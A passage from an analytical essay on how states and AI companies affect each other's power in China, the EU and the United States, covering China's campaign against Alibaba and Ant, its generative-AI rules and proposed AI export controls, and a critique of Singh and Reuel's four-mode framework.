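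The campaign made some kinds of power less concentrated. Merchants could sell on several sites, and in November 2023 PDD, a younger competitor, briefly became worth more than Alibaba, although low prices probably helped PDD more than Alibaba's fine did. Ma also lost control of Ant, whereas the American antitrust cases left founders in charge.

Political power moved to the party, which reduced private owners' ability to oppose it and gave nobody else more. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats, and a similar fund later bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. The American government owns almost 10% of Intel but has no board seat. No Chinese company sued the way Anthropic did, and no independent court or newspaper could have stopped the campaign.

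The campaign did not last. At the end of 2022, with the economy weak, Chinese leaders promised to support platform companies. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with other company founders, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, and a week later Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years. Followers of Poulantzas could call the episode an example of relative autonomy. The episode also gives Block and Lindblom some support, because even a one-party state relented when growth slowed. But the party kept its board seats, and it now wanted these companies to compete with the United States in AI.

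### Chinese controls on AI models

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow the "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the developer must also pass a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator before launch. Under a technical standard, developers assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. The Chinese rules are much closer to licensing than anything in the AI Act, and they focus mainly on speech. Like the AI Act, they exempt research that does not reach the public.

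On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, though foreigners could still use it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk explained that month that companies must register such exports in advance until the final list takes effect. The US government had used export controls against Anthropic's models in June.

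The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. The rules would still give officials a say in which Chinese developers can expand abroad and on what terms, but would do little to reduce any developer's size at home.

### Four ways for states and companies to affect each other

Singh and Reuel sort relations between states and AI companies into four modes, according to who acts and whether the other side gains or loses power. Their main cases are Meta and Russian interference in American elections, the EU's digital laws, DeepSeek in China, and Trump's support for American developers. But all four modes occur in each political system.

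| Mode | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| State weakens company | DMA fine on Google | Halted Ant listing | Blacklisting of Anthropic |
| State strengthens company | French public investment in Mistral | Renewed support for platform companies | Land and permits for data centres |
| Company strengthens state | Developers report incidents to the AI Office | DeepSeek's models in surveillance and censorship | Developers supply the Pentagon |
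| Company weakens state | Meta declines to sign the code of practice | Didi lists in New York, reportedly against officials' wishes | Anthropic limits military use of Claude |

DeepSeek's success has given the company customers and prestige and the state a tool, so their relationship is not simply a contest with one winner. According to Singh and Reuel, hundreds of Chinese products and government services, including surveillance systems, use DeepSeek's models, and Chinese media treat the company's success as proof that the country can withstand American export controls. The framework describes this case well, and it also fits the changes in Alibaba's fortunes better than an account in which the party steadily takes control.

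The framework describes what states do but explains little of it. It gives no way to predict when a state will switch from one mode to another, and since almost any event fits one of the four modes, no event could disprove it. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of power and cannot always tell whether a company meant to weaken a state. They also leave out later countermeasures, which can change the conclusion. For example, an account that ended in 2021 would make the Ant listing look like a lasting defeat for Chinese technology companies.

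The framework also includes only two parties, the state and the company. DeepSeek and the Chinese government can both gain power while Chinese citizens lose it, and the same could happen if an American developer helped its government watch Americans. A third column for the public would show whether a change concentrates power or only moves it between the state and the company.

### What so few cases can show

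Three political systems are far too few to isolate a cause. Suppose researchers list six differences between the EU and China: elections, independent courts, a free press, home-grown developers, military rivalry with Washington and state-owned banks. Any one of these, or any combination, could explain a difference in policy, which gives 63 possible explanations (2⁶ − 1). The systems also influence one another. Chinese leaders returned to favouring technology companies in response to American chip controls, and European officials watch for Trump's reaction.

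Changes within one jurisdiction are somewhat better evidence. China reversed its treatment of Alibaba between 2020 and 2025 under the same party and leader, so the type of political system cannot be the whole explanation. The leaders' priorities at the time must matter too. The European Commission went from refusing any pause to proposing one in less than five months, under the same president and treaties.

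### Rules for companies based elsewhere

The EU can restrain a foreign developer that wants European customers. It can fine the company or keep a model off the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic have answered its requests. Singh and Reuel also expect a "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, in which companies follow European rules everywhere because one set of procedures is cheaper than two. The effect is most likely for tests on the model itself, which a developer has to run only once. A company can easily limit other changes to Europe, including labels on AI-generated pictures and a choice of search engines.

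European rules affect decisions made in California only indirectly. The Commission cannot change who controls Anthropic or make a developer offer its best model in Europe. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in the spring, the EU's cybersecurity agency had to rely on the company's offer of access, because the AI Office could not yet demand it. A developer can also leave the European market, though leaving becomes more expensive with each new customer there.

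China restrains foreign developers mostly by keeping them out. Few of the leading American chatbots are legally available there, and several American companies block Chinese users themselves. This limits the power of OpenAI and Anthropic in China, but it also protects Chinese developers from foreign competition. Chinese rules have little effect on how the American companies behave elsewhere, because companies with no sales in China don't risk losing any by ignoring those rules.
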